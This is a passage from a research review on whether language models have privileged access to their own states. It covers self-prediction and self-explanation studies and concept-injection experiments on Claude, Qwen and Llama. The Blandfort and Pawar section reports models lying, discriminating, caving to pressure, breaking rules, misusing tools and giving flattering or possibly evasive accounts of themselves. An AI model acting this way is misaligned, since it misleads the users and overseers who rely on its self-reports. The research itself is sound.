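Llama 3.1 8B explained itself better than Alibaba's similarly sized Qwen3-8B or a Llama almost nine times as large could explain it. In general, explainers did better the more their activations resembled the target's. The inner-eye hypothesis predicts this kind of similarity effect, but the evidence comes from only four other models, three of which are Llamas.

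Other results in the same table count against privileged access. Llama 3 8B, a different model from the target, did just as well. When Google's Gemma 2 9B was the target, it scored 43.5 on its own features, while the version that Google had further trained to follow instructions scored 57.1 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 34.5. Being similar to the target evidently helps, but in these comparisons being the target added nothing, and skill at following instructions helped more.

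A simple explanation is that each model works best with activations in its own format. The 70B Llama's activations are longer lists of numbers than the 8B model's, so it needed a conversion step to take in the smaller model's features. The 70B model scored 63.9 when the researchers started this step from random numbers and trained it along with everything else, and 74.1 when they first trained it to match the two models' activations on ordinary text. The better conversion closed about five sixths of the gap on features and a little over half of the gap on complete activations.

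Other results fit this too. With under 1% of the training features, Llama 3.1 8B reached 71% of its final score from the judge, while Qwen reached 35%, as we would expect if Qwen had to learn the format first. Without any training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.3 on complete activations when asked to define the inserted "word". This is higher than Qwen or the 70B model scored after training, although it is the best of five attempts, each of which scaled up the activations by a different amount.

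The advantage is therefore something like the ease of reading one's own handwriting. A stranger can read the same page more slowly, and someone with similar handwriting may read it just as easily. Privileged access requires a source that the outsider lacks, but the experimenters gave both models the same activations. They also took those activations from a separate run, so the explainer was not observing anything it was doing at the time. The task measures how well a model can read activations it is given, and provides little evidence about whether it can access them unaided.

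### What would have changed the answer

The format argument does not cover all of Li and colleagues' findings. In their second task, they ran a model on "Paris is the capital of" and replaced some of its activations with those from a run on "Rome is the capital of", a technique called activation patching. The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change and, if so, to what. Qwen3-8B's predictions about itself were exactly right 64.0% of the time, compared with 54.1% for Llama 3.1 8B's predictions about Qwen. Llama's predictions about itself were exactly right 48.6% of the time, compared with 41.7% for Qwen's predictions about Llama.

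In a further test, the researchers trained the self-explainers without showing them the inserted activations, giving them only the text and the location of the swap. Qwen still scored 59.9% on itself and Llama 45.2%, and both did better than the outsider that had seen the activations. Their advantage can't come from reading activations in their own format, because they had none to read.

Their third task used only text. They added a hint such as "The answer is B" to a multiple-choice exam question and asked what the target model would answer without it. When predicting Qwen's answers, Qwen was right 83.4% of the time and Llama 58.1%. When predicting Llama's, Llama was right 63.8% of the time and Qwen 56.7%. Assuming, as before, that the effects add up, explaining itself raised a model's accuracy by about 16 percentage points, and Qwen was the better explainer by about 9.

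Self-simulation would explain this. A model can work out what it would answer without the hint by ignoring the hint and answering the question, while an outsider has to know which exam questions Qwen gets wrong and which wrong answer it gives. This is privileged access in the same sense as in Binder and colleagues' experiment. It also has the same limitation, because the model doesn't need to learn anything general about how hints affect it.

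Training a model to explain itself changes its behavior, as self-prediction training does, and this change provides stronger evidence of self-knowledge. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's explanations would follow its old behavior or its new behavior. They trained Qwen3-8B only on explanations of its original behavior and penalized it for departing from its original answers, but its answers still changed somewhat. Where the old and new behavior called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behavior 79% of the time on exam questions with hints, 82% for verdicts on people's conduct in Reddit stories, and 63% for refusals of requests.

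To check whether the new behavior was simply easier to explain, the researchers trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen on the changed model's answers and explanations. On the hint questions, the copy predicted the changed model's explanations 78.5% of the time, compared with about 88% for the changed model itself. This is a demanding control because the copy started from the same weights and would have had no trouble with the format.

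In another test, they trained the model to give particular answers to nonsense exam questions, without explanations for those answers. The model then correctly explained its behavior on the questions 90.5% of the time, while a version that had not been trained on them did no better than chance.

Guo and colleagues also patched the model's activations at many places and measured how much each patch changed the model's answer and how much it changed the explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89, which suggests that the model largely uses the same computation for both. In a model trained without the penalty, the correlation was only 0.53. That model's behavior drifted much further, and its explanations matched its old behavior better than its new behavior.

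They propose that this coupling arises only if the labels agree reasonably well with the model's current behavior throughout training. When they varied the agreement directly, coupling appeared at about 70% agreement and broke down at 60%. But changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, produced results that did not fit this explanation, and they describe it as incomplete. They also trained and tested each model on a single kind of cue.

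### When the outsider catches up

Hints planted by researchers are an artificial test. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, looked for odd behavior in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script with a function that picked a random number, and it misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 responses. When an AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30. The researchers turned thousands of such experiments into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change a particular behavior. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed the behavior's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and no if it had changed it by 15 or less.

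They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on such questions. They trained each model once on 23,944 examples about itself and once on the same number about the other model. On nearly 1,500 new questions about Qwen and nearly 1,400 about Llama, the other model did as well as the model itself. So did Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model that had no training on either target and had only read the conversation. Another model could apparently infer from the text whatever the smaller models had learned about themselves.

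Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, found something similar with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers instead of having it imitate examples. They asked models questions about themselves, ranging from how likely they are to solve a problem to which part of a prompt matters most. Strong models can fail at these questions. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both predicted that a short misleading statement would not change their answer to a simple arithmetic problem, but it changed nearly every answer they gave.

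Training improved the scores of all three models Zeng and colleagues tried. To compare how well models predict themselves and each other, they trained models to estimate how likely an edit was to change an answer. Qwen3-8B predicted Llama 3.1 8B's behavior better than Llama did. Between Qwen and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, however, a model had an advantage when predicting its own behavior. They conclude that a model's general ability matters at least as much as whether it is predicting itself.

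As in Kadavath and colleagues' experiment, an outside model's greater skill could be masking a real advantage from being the target. The self-advantage was visible in Li and colleagues' hint task because it was larger than the difference in skill.

### Why the results differ

The hint task, which concerns behavior, produced one of the largest advantages for models explaining themselves. Some closely related models described the target model's internal features as well as the target did, or better. These results don't fit the expectation that models have an advantage in explaining their internals but none in explaining their behavior.

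The type of training doesn't explain the difference either, since Li and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues both fine-tuned on examples with known answers and got opposite results. The strength of the outsider doesn't explain it, at least for these two studies, because both used Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. But strength may well explain why Qwen beat Llama in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, and Opus would be a strong outsider in any of these experiments.

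A better explanation is that the advantage appears when the model can compute the relevant answer in one forward pass, as it can with the single-letter answer to an exam question. A model can't compute in one pass whether a change of wording will make a mistake rarer over 30 long responses. It has to judge from what it knows about models and prompts, and an outsider can do the same. Zeng and colleagues' questions about how often an answer would change also concern many responses.

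Guo and colleagues' results show a similar pattern on a smaller scale. The explanations followed the model's current behavior least closely for refusals, where the label depended on a whole written response. Binder and colleagues' results for later words and for sycophancy also fit this pattern.

Karvonen and colleagues offer two other possibilities. The effect may be fragile, or a model may need to learn the target's general habits before it can use any private information. The questions were so varied that both models may still have been learning those habits, in which case a self-advantage should appear with more data. If self-simulation is the whole explanation, more data should not help much, but shorter responses should. None of these studies varied response length while keeping the models and questions the same, so the self-simulation explanation remains a conjecture.

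They also tested whether behavioral drift was the cause by adding a penalty like Guo and colleagues' to Qwen's training. The penalty kept Qwen's ordinary behavior almost unchanged but did not make Qwen's predictions about itself more accurate.

Better reading of activations might not have helped either. In a separate experiment, Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools that describe a model's activations and asked it to predict the effects of edits on Gemma 3 27B. It ranked a true claim above a false one 81.4% of the time without the tools, and between 80.8% and 81.2% with them. The tools usually picked up both what the edit changed and the behavior in question. But when the researchers checked one tool's descriptions for 479 edits that did change the behavior, they found a statement that one caused the other in only three cases. This is similar to Humphrey's example of the nerve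 cell, whose firing doesn't help predict what anyone will do.

Self-simulation gives a model useful information about itself, but it could make other models harder to understand. In one experiment, Guo and colleagues replaced all of Qwen's training explanations with explanations of Llama's behavior, while the penalty kept Qwen answering as it had before. The two sets of explanations agreed on only 53% of examples. Qwen's accuracy about itself fell from 88% to 69%, but its explanations still matched its own behavior better than they matched Llama's.

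## What models say about themselves without training, compared with what outsiders can say

Most of the self-advantages described so far appeared only after researchers trained a model to report on itself. But ordinary chatbots also answer questions about how they work and what they would do. If those answers draw on information unavailable to outsiders, then ordinary training can produce self-access as a by-product, as it would have to if models have an inner eye of their own. Otherwise, models trained to report on themselves may have learned something that most models lack.

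### Judging sentences and predicting words

Linguists often study grammar by asking native speakers whether a sentence sounds right. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tested whether this method works on language models, whose answers researchers can check. Researchers can calculate the probability that a model would produce a sentence, without asking the model, by multiplying the probabilities it gives to the sentence's successive tokens.

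Song and colleagues used pairs of sentences that differ in one feature, such as "The keys to the cabinet are on the desk" and the same sentence with "is". They measured each model's preference within a pair in two ways. The direct measure was the difference between the two sentences' log probabilities. For the other measure, they numbered the sentences, asked the model which was better, and compared the probabilities it gave to the replies "1" and "2". Five of the eight wordings of this question asked about English, and the other three asked which sentence the model itself would produce.

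They then correlated the answers of each of 21 open models with its own direct preferences and with those of every other model. If models can consult their own probabilities, a model's answers should match its own preferences better than other models' preferences. On both measures, the models usually favored the grammatical sentence, so they had understood the question. The main analysis used only the 294 sentence pairs on which at least 5% of the models disagreed, to leave room for differences between models.

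A model's answers matched its own preferences slightly better than they matched an unrelated model's, by about 0.03. But a model's answers also tend to match the preferences of similar models, and a model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues therefore used a regression to control for how similar each pair of models' direct preferences were. The self-advantage then disappeared, and a model's answers matched its own preferences slightly less well than similarity alone would predict.

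The OLMo family, from the Allen Institute for AI, includes models trained on the same data in different orders. An OLMo model's answers correlated at 0.145 on average with the preferences of the other OLMo models and at 0.134 with its own preferences, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a second experiment, Song and colleagues asked models which of two words should come next in four sets of text: Wikipedia sentences, recent news sentences, grammatical nonsense, and strings of random words. The last two sets have no right answers, so models have less reason to agree with each other, and any private information a model has about itself should be easier to detect. They found no self-advantage on any of the four sets.

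This is good evidence against a large effect, but it doesn't rule out a small one. In the grammar experiment, even a model's correlation with itself never exceeded 0.25, so its answers carried little information about any model's probabilities. The comparison with near-twins is also limited, because a model that could read its own preferences perfectly would match its twin's almost as well. Less similar models provide a better test, but there the conclusion depends on the regression, which assumes a linear relationship between similarity and matching.

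### What similarity can explain

Song and colleagues raised the same objection to Binder and colleagues' finding that trained models predict themselves better than other models predict them. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, so that experiment could not show whether an advantage in predicting Llama came from being Llama or only from being similar to it. A very similar model, trained on the same examples, might have predicted Llama about as well as Llama did. In Li and colleagues' experiments on trained explainers, a model closely related to the target described the target's features as well as the target itself did.

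*Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey, sets these results side by side and calls the evidence mixed (*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026)).

The conflict is smaller than it seems, because self-simulation would produce a similarity effect. Suppose two models agree on 95% of prompts, and each predicts both itself and the other by working out its own answer. The self-advantage would be 5 points, the rate at which the models disagree, and a regression that controlled for similarity would remove it. A dissimilar predictor with only a record of one model's behavior would still predict that model less accurately than either of the two would. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* also accepts both findings, on the grounds that a model predicts itself best because it can use its own learned abstractions. The similarity effect is therefore evidence against a special faculty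 for self-knowledge, but not against privileged access through self-simulation.

Choosing a next word takes about one forward pass, and trained models have the clearest self-advantage on tasks of that kind. Untrained models had no self-advantage on word prediction, so having the information available in one pass is apparently not enough. A model may also have to learn to use that information when answering a question about itself.

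In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about untrained models. Their tasks included having models predict a particular word of their own reply, predict their choice in an ethical dilemma, and work out which of five similar questions had produced a reply. Models did better on tasks about themselves than other models did on the same tasks about them (p = 0.021). But the researchers compared each model with an average over other models and didn't account for similarity. Other models are, on average, fairly unlike the target, so the similarity effect alone could produce this result.

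One of their findings is harder to explain that way. They asked GPT-5.2 to predict, without reasoning, what it would choose after reasoning about a dilemma. These predictions matched its choices after reasoning more closely than its immediate answers to the same dilemmas did. The predictions may reflect some self-knowledge about how reasoning changes GPT-5.2's answers. They could also reflect general knowledge of how reasoning tends to change any AI model's answers, in which case an outsider could make the same predictions.

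### Private information that nobody reports

Agreement between models can also hide private information. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict whether a target model would answer a question correctly, using activations recorded while either that model or another one read the question. Over all questions, the other model's activations were usually as useful as the target's own. However, two models were typically both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of math questions, so evidence that one would answer correctly was usually evidence that the other would too.

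When Ashuach and colleagues looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, the target's own activations predicted its correctness about 5% better than the outsider's did on factual questions, but no better in math. This selection handicaps the outsider, because the target fails every question the outsider gets right, so signs that the outsider will succeed become misleading. But the math questions went through the same selection, so the handicap can't be the whole explanation. Models plausibly differ more in which facts they have memorized than in which problems they find hard. The result shows that a model's activations contain private information about what it knows, but since a classifier built by researchers read those activations, it leaves open whether the model can report that information itself.

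The opposite mistake is to conclude that a model is reading its activations when it is only reading the text. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B saw sentences about people's conduct, each with a label that depended on the model's own activations, and had to label new sentences. Its accuracy was well above chance. *Can LLMs Introspect?* reports two checks of this result. A classifier that saw only the numbers representing the words before any layer had processed them did as well as the model. When the labels still depended on the activations but no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would get by always guessing the more common label.

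### Guessing one's own temperature

Some of the disagreement is about what should count as introspection. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, proposed a lenient definition, under which a model's report about itself is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and that state helped cause the report. They deliberately did not require privileged access. Their definition fits accounts on which people understand themselves in much the same way as they understand others, though they took no position on whether those accounts are correct.

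Comșa and Shanahan illustrated their definition of introspection with Google's Gemini models. One wrote a poem about elephants and then described a creative process that included having "read the poem aloud several times", which it could not do. They thought the model was imitating human writers' accounts of their work, and did not count its description as introspection.

In their other example, Gemini wrote a sentence about elephants and then judged from it whether its own temperature was high or low. At a low temperature, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high temperature, it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "high". Comșa and Shanahan counted this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the sentence, which in turn affected the answer. They offered it as an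 illustration and noted that the model's judgments were not always right.

Song, Hu and Mahowald, with Harvey Lederman, replied in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. They imagined an experimenter who takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows him the thermometer when he wakes. If he reads it and says he has a fever, his report is accurate and his fever helped cause it, but anyone else could have read the thermometer. On their definition, an introspective process must give information about an internal state more reliably than any process that a third party with no special knowledge of the situation could use with the same amount of computation or less.

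They tested the temperature reports on two GPT and two newer Gemini models. They asked each model for a sentence about elephants, unicorns or murlocs (creatures from a video game), at temperatures from 0 to 2. The prompt asked for a factual sentence, a "crazy" one or did not specify. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after writing a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. In a second test, each model judged the temperature used for sentences that it or another model had written. No model did better than chance, and the models judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's.

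Reports that are right only as often as guesses fail the undemanding definition too. But this doesn't show that Comșa and Shanahan's example was a fluke, because the Gemini versions they used were no longer available and the request for crazy sentences was meant to outweigh the effect of temperature on style. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes only that the reports follow surface cues that anyone could use.

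A model could still in principle detect a high temperature from the probabilities it computed for each token, because unlikely tokens are picked more often at high temperatures. Another model would have to estimate those probabilities. The lack of any self-advantage suggests that these models don't use this information.

The stricter definition also has a difficulty, because whether a model counts as introspecting depends on what the third party may do. Anyone who can prompt Llama can ask it the original question and read the second letter of its answer. This takes no more work than Llama's simulation of itself and is more reliable, so if the third party may do it, self-simulation would not count as introspection. The reply to Comșa and Shanahan makes this argument about a model that silently writes a sentence and then judges its temperature, yet it cites Binder and colleagues' experiment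 as evidence of privileged access. The two positions are consistent only if the third party has a record of the model's behavior but can't run the model. That is the right kind of third party for the inner-eye hypothesis, because Humphrey's behaviourist could watch other people but could not run their brains on a new problem to see what they would do.

### Predicting one's own habits

Blandfort and Pawar asked models about more consequential behavior than the second letter of an answer or the sampling temperature. Their nine evaluations measured, among other things, how often a model discriminates between applicants, gives up a correct answer under pressure, lies, or breaks an airline's rules to satisfy a customer. They tested six small and midsize models and three more capable ones, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They ran each of those three with and without reasoning, which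 made twelve entries.

Each evaluation covers several conditions, which are academic subjects in the case of giving in to pressure. The researchers measured how often a model dropped a correct answer in each subject when the user insisted on a different answer, and asked the model to predict these rates. As in their training experiments, the score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates. Suppose a model gives in 10% of the time in arithmetic, 30% in history and 60% in philosophy. If it predicts 0%, 5% and 10%, its predictions are much too low, but they correlate almost perfectly with its behavior because they are higher for the subjects where it gives in more often. A model that predicts the same rate for every subject scores zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this, predicting that it would never give in.

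Blandfort and Pawar varied how much the model knew and whom the question was about. They left out cases where the measured rates were too noisy to predict, and they wrote down their main claims before scoring the final test data. The table gives average correlations over all evaluations they could score.

| Information given | Model's answers about itself | Same question about "capable AI agents in general" | An outside comparison |
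|---|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 (other models' answers about themselves) |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | not asked | 0.28 (Claude Sonnet 4, given the same record) |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 (other models' answers about themselves) |

More information helped, but asking a model about itself never worked better than the alternatives. When shown the exact questions, a model predicted its behavior about as well when asked about AI agents in general as when asked about itself, since the difference between 0.24 and 0.28 is within the margin of error. A model's record was also more useful to Claude Sonnet 4 than to the model itself. In a further test, the smaller models did no better with their own records than with one another's.

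The 0.35 should be treated with some caution because it comes from averaging several models' answers. Averaging cancels out some of their individual errors, so a group could beat a single model even if that model had a little private knowledge. Blandfort and Pawar made a fairer comparison by scoring each model's answers against every model's behavior. The answers correlated at 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behavior of the others, a self-advantage of 0.02. The self-advantage was similar for questions about AI agents in general.

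They also found no clear improvement with scale. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the more capable models' self-reports scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models', with an uncertainty range of −0.12 to 0.17, so a modest improvement is still possible. When the more capable models predicted themselves better, they also predicted other models better.

### A theory of AI assistants

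Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models answer questions about themselves from a general theory of how AI assistants behave, probably learned from text about them. Each model gave much the same answers when asked again, so the answers were not random, but different models also gave similar answers. On the discrimination test, the smaller models' self-reports correlated at 0.74 with one another but at only 0.35 with each model's own behavior.

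This resembles what Nisbett and Wilson found in people, and it fits Carruthers's view that we know ourselves the same way we understand others. But here the models' knowledge of others was quite limited. The average measured behavior of the other models predicted a model's behavior at 0.53, much better than any of the models' statements did.

The word "you" mainly made the models' answers about themselves more flattering. On the six evaluations where a high rate is bad, models that had only a description of the evaluation estimated their own rates at 15 percentage points below those of AI agents in general. When models had the exact questions, the gap was 9 points. For accuracy on exam questions, where a high rate is good, models estimated their own rates as higher than those of AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar did this analysis after seeing the test results, so it is less secure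 than the claims they had fixed in advance.

A model might know how it behaves but be unwilling to admit it. Blandfort and Pawar tested this with a technique pollsters use for embarrassing questions. They gave the smaller models a list of behaviors and asked only how many they would engage in, so no model had to admit to a particular one. The rates estimated this way did not correlate with the models' behavior. Promising anonymity didn't help either. When the questions were in slang and included a remark that models do this all the time, Llama 4 Maverick's answers about misusing tools were fairly accurate (a correlation of 0.47), but other models' answers were not. Unwillingness may therefore explain some cases, and Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that they can't fully separate it from ignorance.

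### How much there was to know

A model can have knowledge specific to itself only where it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated that about 4% of the predictable variation in exam accuracy was specific to a model, because models find the same subjects hard. For breaking the airline's rules, the figure was about 97%. The failure to find self-knowledge is therefore weak evidence that models lack it in the exam case, but could be much stronger evidence in the airline case.

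The airline test is poorly suited to detecting privileged self-knowledge because it had only seven conditions to score, and models saw only the opening of a long interaction that could go many ways. The discrimination test is better because it had 33 conditions, it measured single decisions, and about three quarters of the variation was specific to the model. Given the exact questions, models scored 0.26 both when asked about themselves and when asked about AI agents in general.

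After Blandfort and Pawar controlled for the average behavior of other models, a model's answers about itself still correlated with its behavior, at 0.15 on the discrimination test and 0.21 on giving in to pressure. This could be self-knowledge, or it could come from reading the questions better, which any careful outsider might also do.

The study also differs from Binder and colleagues' in asking for rates over many questions, which a model can't find by simulating a single answer. But the models that saw the exact questions received them one at a time, and Blandfort and Pawar averaged the replies, so self-simulation was at least possible in those cases.

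Blandfort and Pawar asked models to predict how a named model would do on particular exam questions. In an exploratory analysis, the predictions correlated at 0.28 with the predictor's own performance and at only 0.21 with the named model's. The predictor's own way of answering a question seems to have influenced its prediction, whichever model it was asked about. The finding is tentative, since a related self-advantage on the same exam questions nearly vanished in the final test data. If it holds up, untrained models use private information to predict other models as well as themselves. That would help them predict models that resemble them but mislead them about models that don't.

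## Detecting concepts planted in a model's own activations

When researchers compare a model's knowledge of itself with an outsider's, the result depends on how capable the outsider is, and a better one might match the model. Concept injection avoids this problem. The experimenter changes the model's activations without changing the text it reads, then asks the model whether it detects anything. An outsider who has only the text can only guess, however capable they are.

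### Planting a concept

Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested this on Claude models in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (October 2025). He gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded its activations in one layer just before it replied. He then subtracted the average of activations recorded the same way for many other words, which removed what all such prompts have in common. The result was a concept vector, a list of numbers that roughly represents bread.

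To inject the concept, he multiplied the vector by a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations in the same layer. Suppose the first three activations at some token are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.4, the vector's first three values are 0.5, 0 and 0.3, and the strength is 2. The new activations are 1.2, 1.1 and 0.2, and all later layers compute from these.

Lindsey told the model that he could inject "thoughts" into its mind and would do so on half the trials. He then asked whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about. The injection began just before this question and continued while the model answered.

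A strong enough injection of the concept "bread" makes a model write about bread even if it hasn't detected the injection. Because the model reads its own reply as it writes, it could then guess that something was wrong from seeing bread in an unrelated reply. Lindsey therefore counted a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept. In one reply that failed this test, Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, described its mental state as its "typical amphitheaters", remarked that this was odd, and only then reported a thought about amphitheaters. When a reply opens by reporting an injected thought, all the text before it is the same as in a trial without an injection, so apart from random variation between replies, the difference must come from the activations.

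### Four criteria

Lindsey counts a model's description of its internal state as introspective awareness only if it meets four criteria. Three of them are that the description is accurate, that it is grounded, meaning it would change if the state changed, and that the state influences it internally rather than through text the model has already written. If a model calls itself a transformer because its developers trained it to do so, the description is accurate but not grounded.

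The last criterion is that the model must represent the fact that it is in the state before it says so. Suppose an experimenter stimulates a model so that it is more likely to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model might begin with "I am thinking about", as it would without the stimulation, and then say "love" because that has become the most likely word. This reply meets the first three criteria, but the model had no knowledge of its state until it said the word.

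Asking the model whether it detects an injected thought makes this harder, because an inclination to say "bread" does not by itself produce the answer "yes". Lindsey regards correct detection as indirect evidence for the fourth criterion, which he did not test directly. He would reserve the word "introspection" for access to current states, and he calls the ability that Binder and colleagues trained "self-modeling".

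### How often Claude noticed

Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the model. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal". It also reported injected random vectors, but only in 9 of 100 trials, and only when Lindsey made them as large as a concept vector at four times the usual strength.

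Most trials failed. Weak injections usually went unreported, and very strong ones took over the reply, as when an injection of "vegetables" produced "fruits and vegetables are good for me". In other cases the concept affected the reply, but the model did not report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, Opus 4.1 denied detecting a thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

Lindsey also considered whether injecting a concept such as bread might make the model claim to detect a thought only because that claim let it talk about bread. He changed the prompt so that a model that detected nothing should talk about a concept of its choice, which let it mention bread either way. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials. In another experiment, he injected a word while the model read an unrelated sentence. More often than chance, all the models could both name the word when he asked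 what they were thinking about and copy the sentence exactly, so the injection had not just made them misread the text.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable models he tested, did best, but among the others, the more capable models did not reliably detect more. Models trained only to predict text were no more likely to report an injected thought when there was one than when there wasn't, so the later training as assistants evidently matters. Opus 4.1 is now more than a year old. Researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat the experiment on it because they have no access to its activations, so they have worked with open models instead.

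### Accepting words and controlling thoughts

Models don't need to detect injected concepts in ordinary use. Lindsey looked for a more natural use of self-access by testing how models respond when someone else changes their replies. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the first word that came to mind, and replaced its reply with an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually answered that it was an accident.

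The answer changed when he injected the concept of bread into Opus 4.1's activations on the earlier sentence. The model then often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it. Injecting a different word, or injecting bread after the reply, did not have this effect. The model was apparently checking the word against activations from before the word appeared.

This is closer to what Humphrey had in mind than the main experiment is, because an intention is a state that leads to an action. But the model may not need a stored record of an intention. It could instead use the altered activations of the sentence to work out afresh what it would have said, and arrive at "bread" that way. Lindsey allows for a range of possibilities between these two.

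Lindsey also tested whether models can control their activations. He asked them to copy a sentence while thinking about aquariums, or while not thinking about aquariums, and measured how closely their activations matched the concept vector. The match was closer when models were told to think about aquariums, but in most models it was above the usual level even when they were told not to. Promising a reward for thinking about aquariums worked about as well as an instruction. All the models did this, including the weaker ones. Lindsey points out that such control may not need introspective awareness. The results show that instructions affect activations, but not that the model knows what its activations are.

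### The tendency to say yes

An injection might make a model answer yes to every question, as a drug might do to a person. If asked whether it had received an injection, the model would then say yes and be right without having noticed anything.

In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that injecting concepts into Llama 3.1 8B can push it towards answering "yes" even to unrelated questions. The model heavily favours "no" when asked about injections, so they counted a detection whenever an injection moved it towards "yes". By this measure, it detected the strongest injections in its first layer 97% of the time. But those injections moved it just as far towards "yes" when it was asked whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two questions correlated at 0.999. Even the strongest injections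 typically left "no" more likely, raising the odds of "yes" from about 1:50 to about 1:2.

Lindsey had run a similar control on Opus 4.1 and found no increase in "yes" answers to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found little general bias in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They injected 821 concepts. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injected thought in 4% to 54% of its coherent replies and Llama in 4% to 32%. Neither model reported one in any trial without an injection.

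But questions about breathing underwater may be too easy a control because they don't resemble the question about injected thoughts, so Lederman and Mahowald also asked questions that do. At one setting where detection worked well, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it was as likely to say that another model had received an injection as that it had. But at some layers, it reported its own injections more often than it said yes to any of these questions. Qwen therefore does have a yes-bias, which depends on the wording, but the bias explains only part of the effect in this model.

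Asking a question that can't be answered with "yes" is a cleaner way to deal with the bias. Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one, and asked which it was. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. It could also tell which of two sentences had received the stronger injection up to 83% of the time. It could do both only when the injections were in the early layers. So the model had some access to what had happened to its activations, even though its "yes" answers were uninformative.

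In these tests, the model was told that an injection had taken place. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (Zou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added the option of answering "none". The researchers injected a concept at one of ten labelled words or nowhere, and scored only the first token of the answer. Gemma 3 12B identified the right word in 66% of trials with an injection and answered "none" in 88% of those without. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 44% and 63%, and when the labels were digits in a random order, it reported an injection in 87% of the trials that had none. These results are best cases, because the researchers had picked the concepts, layers and strengths that worked well in earlier trials. Random vectors of the same size did not work, so the size of the disturbance can't fully explain the results.

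### Asking after the injection has ended

In Lindsey's main experiment, the injection continued while the model answered, so it could have affected how the model processed the question or chose its words. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected a concept only while Qwen2.5-Coder-32B processed the opening of a conversation, whose text they had fixed in advance. They stopped the injection before asking the model about it, so any trace had to be in the activations the model had stored for the earlier tokens.

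With a plain question, the injection raised the probability of "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. The researchers then added a document to the prompt that explained how a model could in principle consult its earlier activations and included the summary of Lindsey's paper. With the document, the probability of correctly answering "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the probability of falsely answering "yes" without one rose only to 0.8%. Filler text of the same length had only a minor effect on this question.

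False positives did not rise, so the document did not simply make the model more agreeable. Injections changed the answers to factual questions with clear answers by less than 0.2 points. But on questions the model tends to get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, they shifted the model toward "yes" by up to 25.8 points. With some prompts, this shift was larger than the one on the question about injections. The effect may therefore come partly from injections changing answers the model is unsure of, and the document may have made the model less sure that it can't introspect.

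The researchers also tested whether the model could tell which of nine concepts they had injected. They listed the concepts in random order and asked for a number, so an inclination to say "bread" would not have helped. They measured its success in bits, where each bit halves the number of possibilities. The document raised the score from 0.61 to 1.05 bits, enough to narrow nine possibilities to between four and five. With the best prompt, the model's preferences just before its last layers carried 1.66 bits, enough to narrow them to about three. It nearly always identified "programming" and never identified "cats" or "bread".

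It is unclear what the prompt needs to contain. With the document, Qwen did better when Pearson-Vogel and colleagues falsely told it that they had fine-tuned its weights than when they correctly described the injection. The average of its accuracies on trials with and without an injection was 84% with the false description and 70% with the true one. In Llama 3.3 70B, the same document reduced accuracy from 75% to 38%. Failure to detect injections with one prompt is therefore weak evidence that a model can't detect them, and success with one prompt doesn't reliably predict success with another.

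### Noticing something without knowing what

In Lindsey's successful trials, the model both detects an injection and names the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that only the detection comes from introspection. In their account, the model detects that something is unusual, guesses what it is, and is right when the injection happens to push the correct word into its reply.

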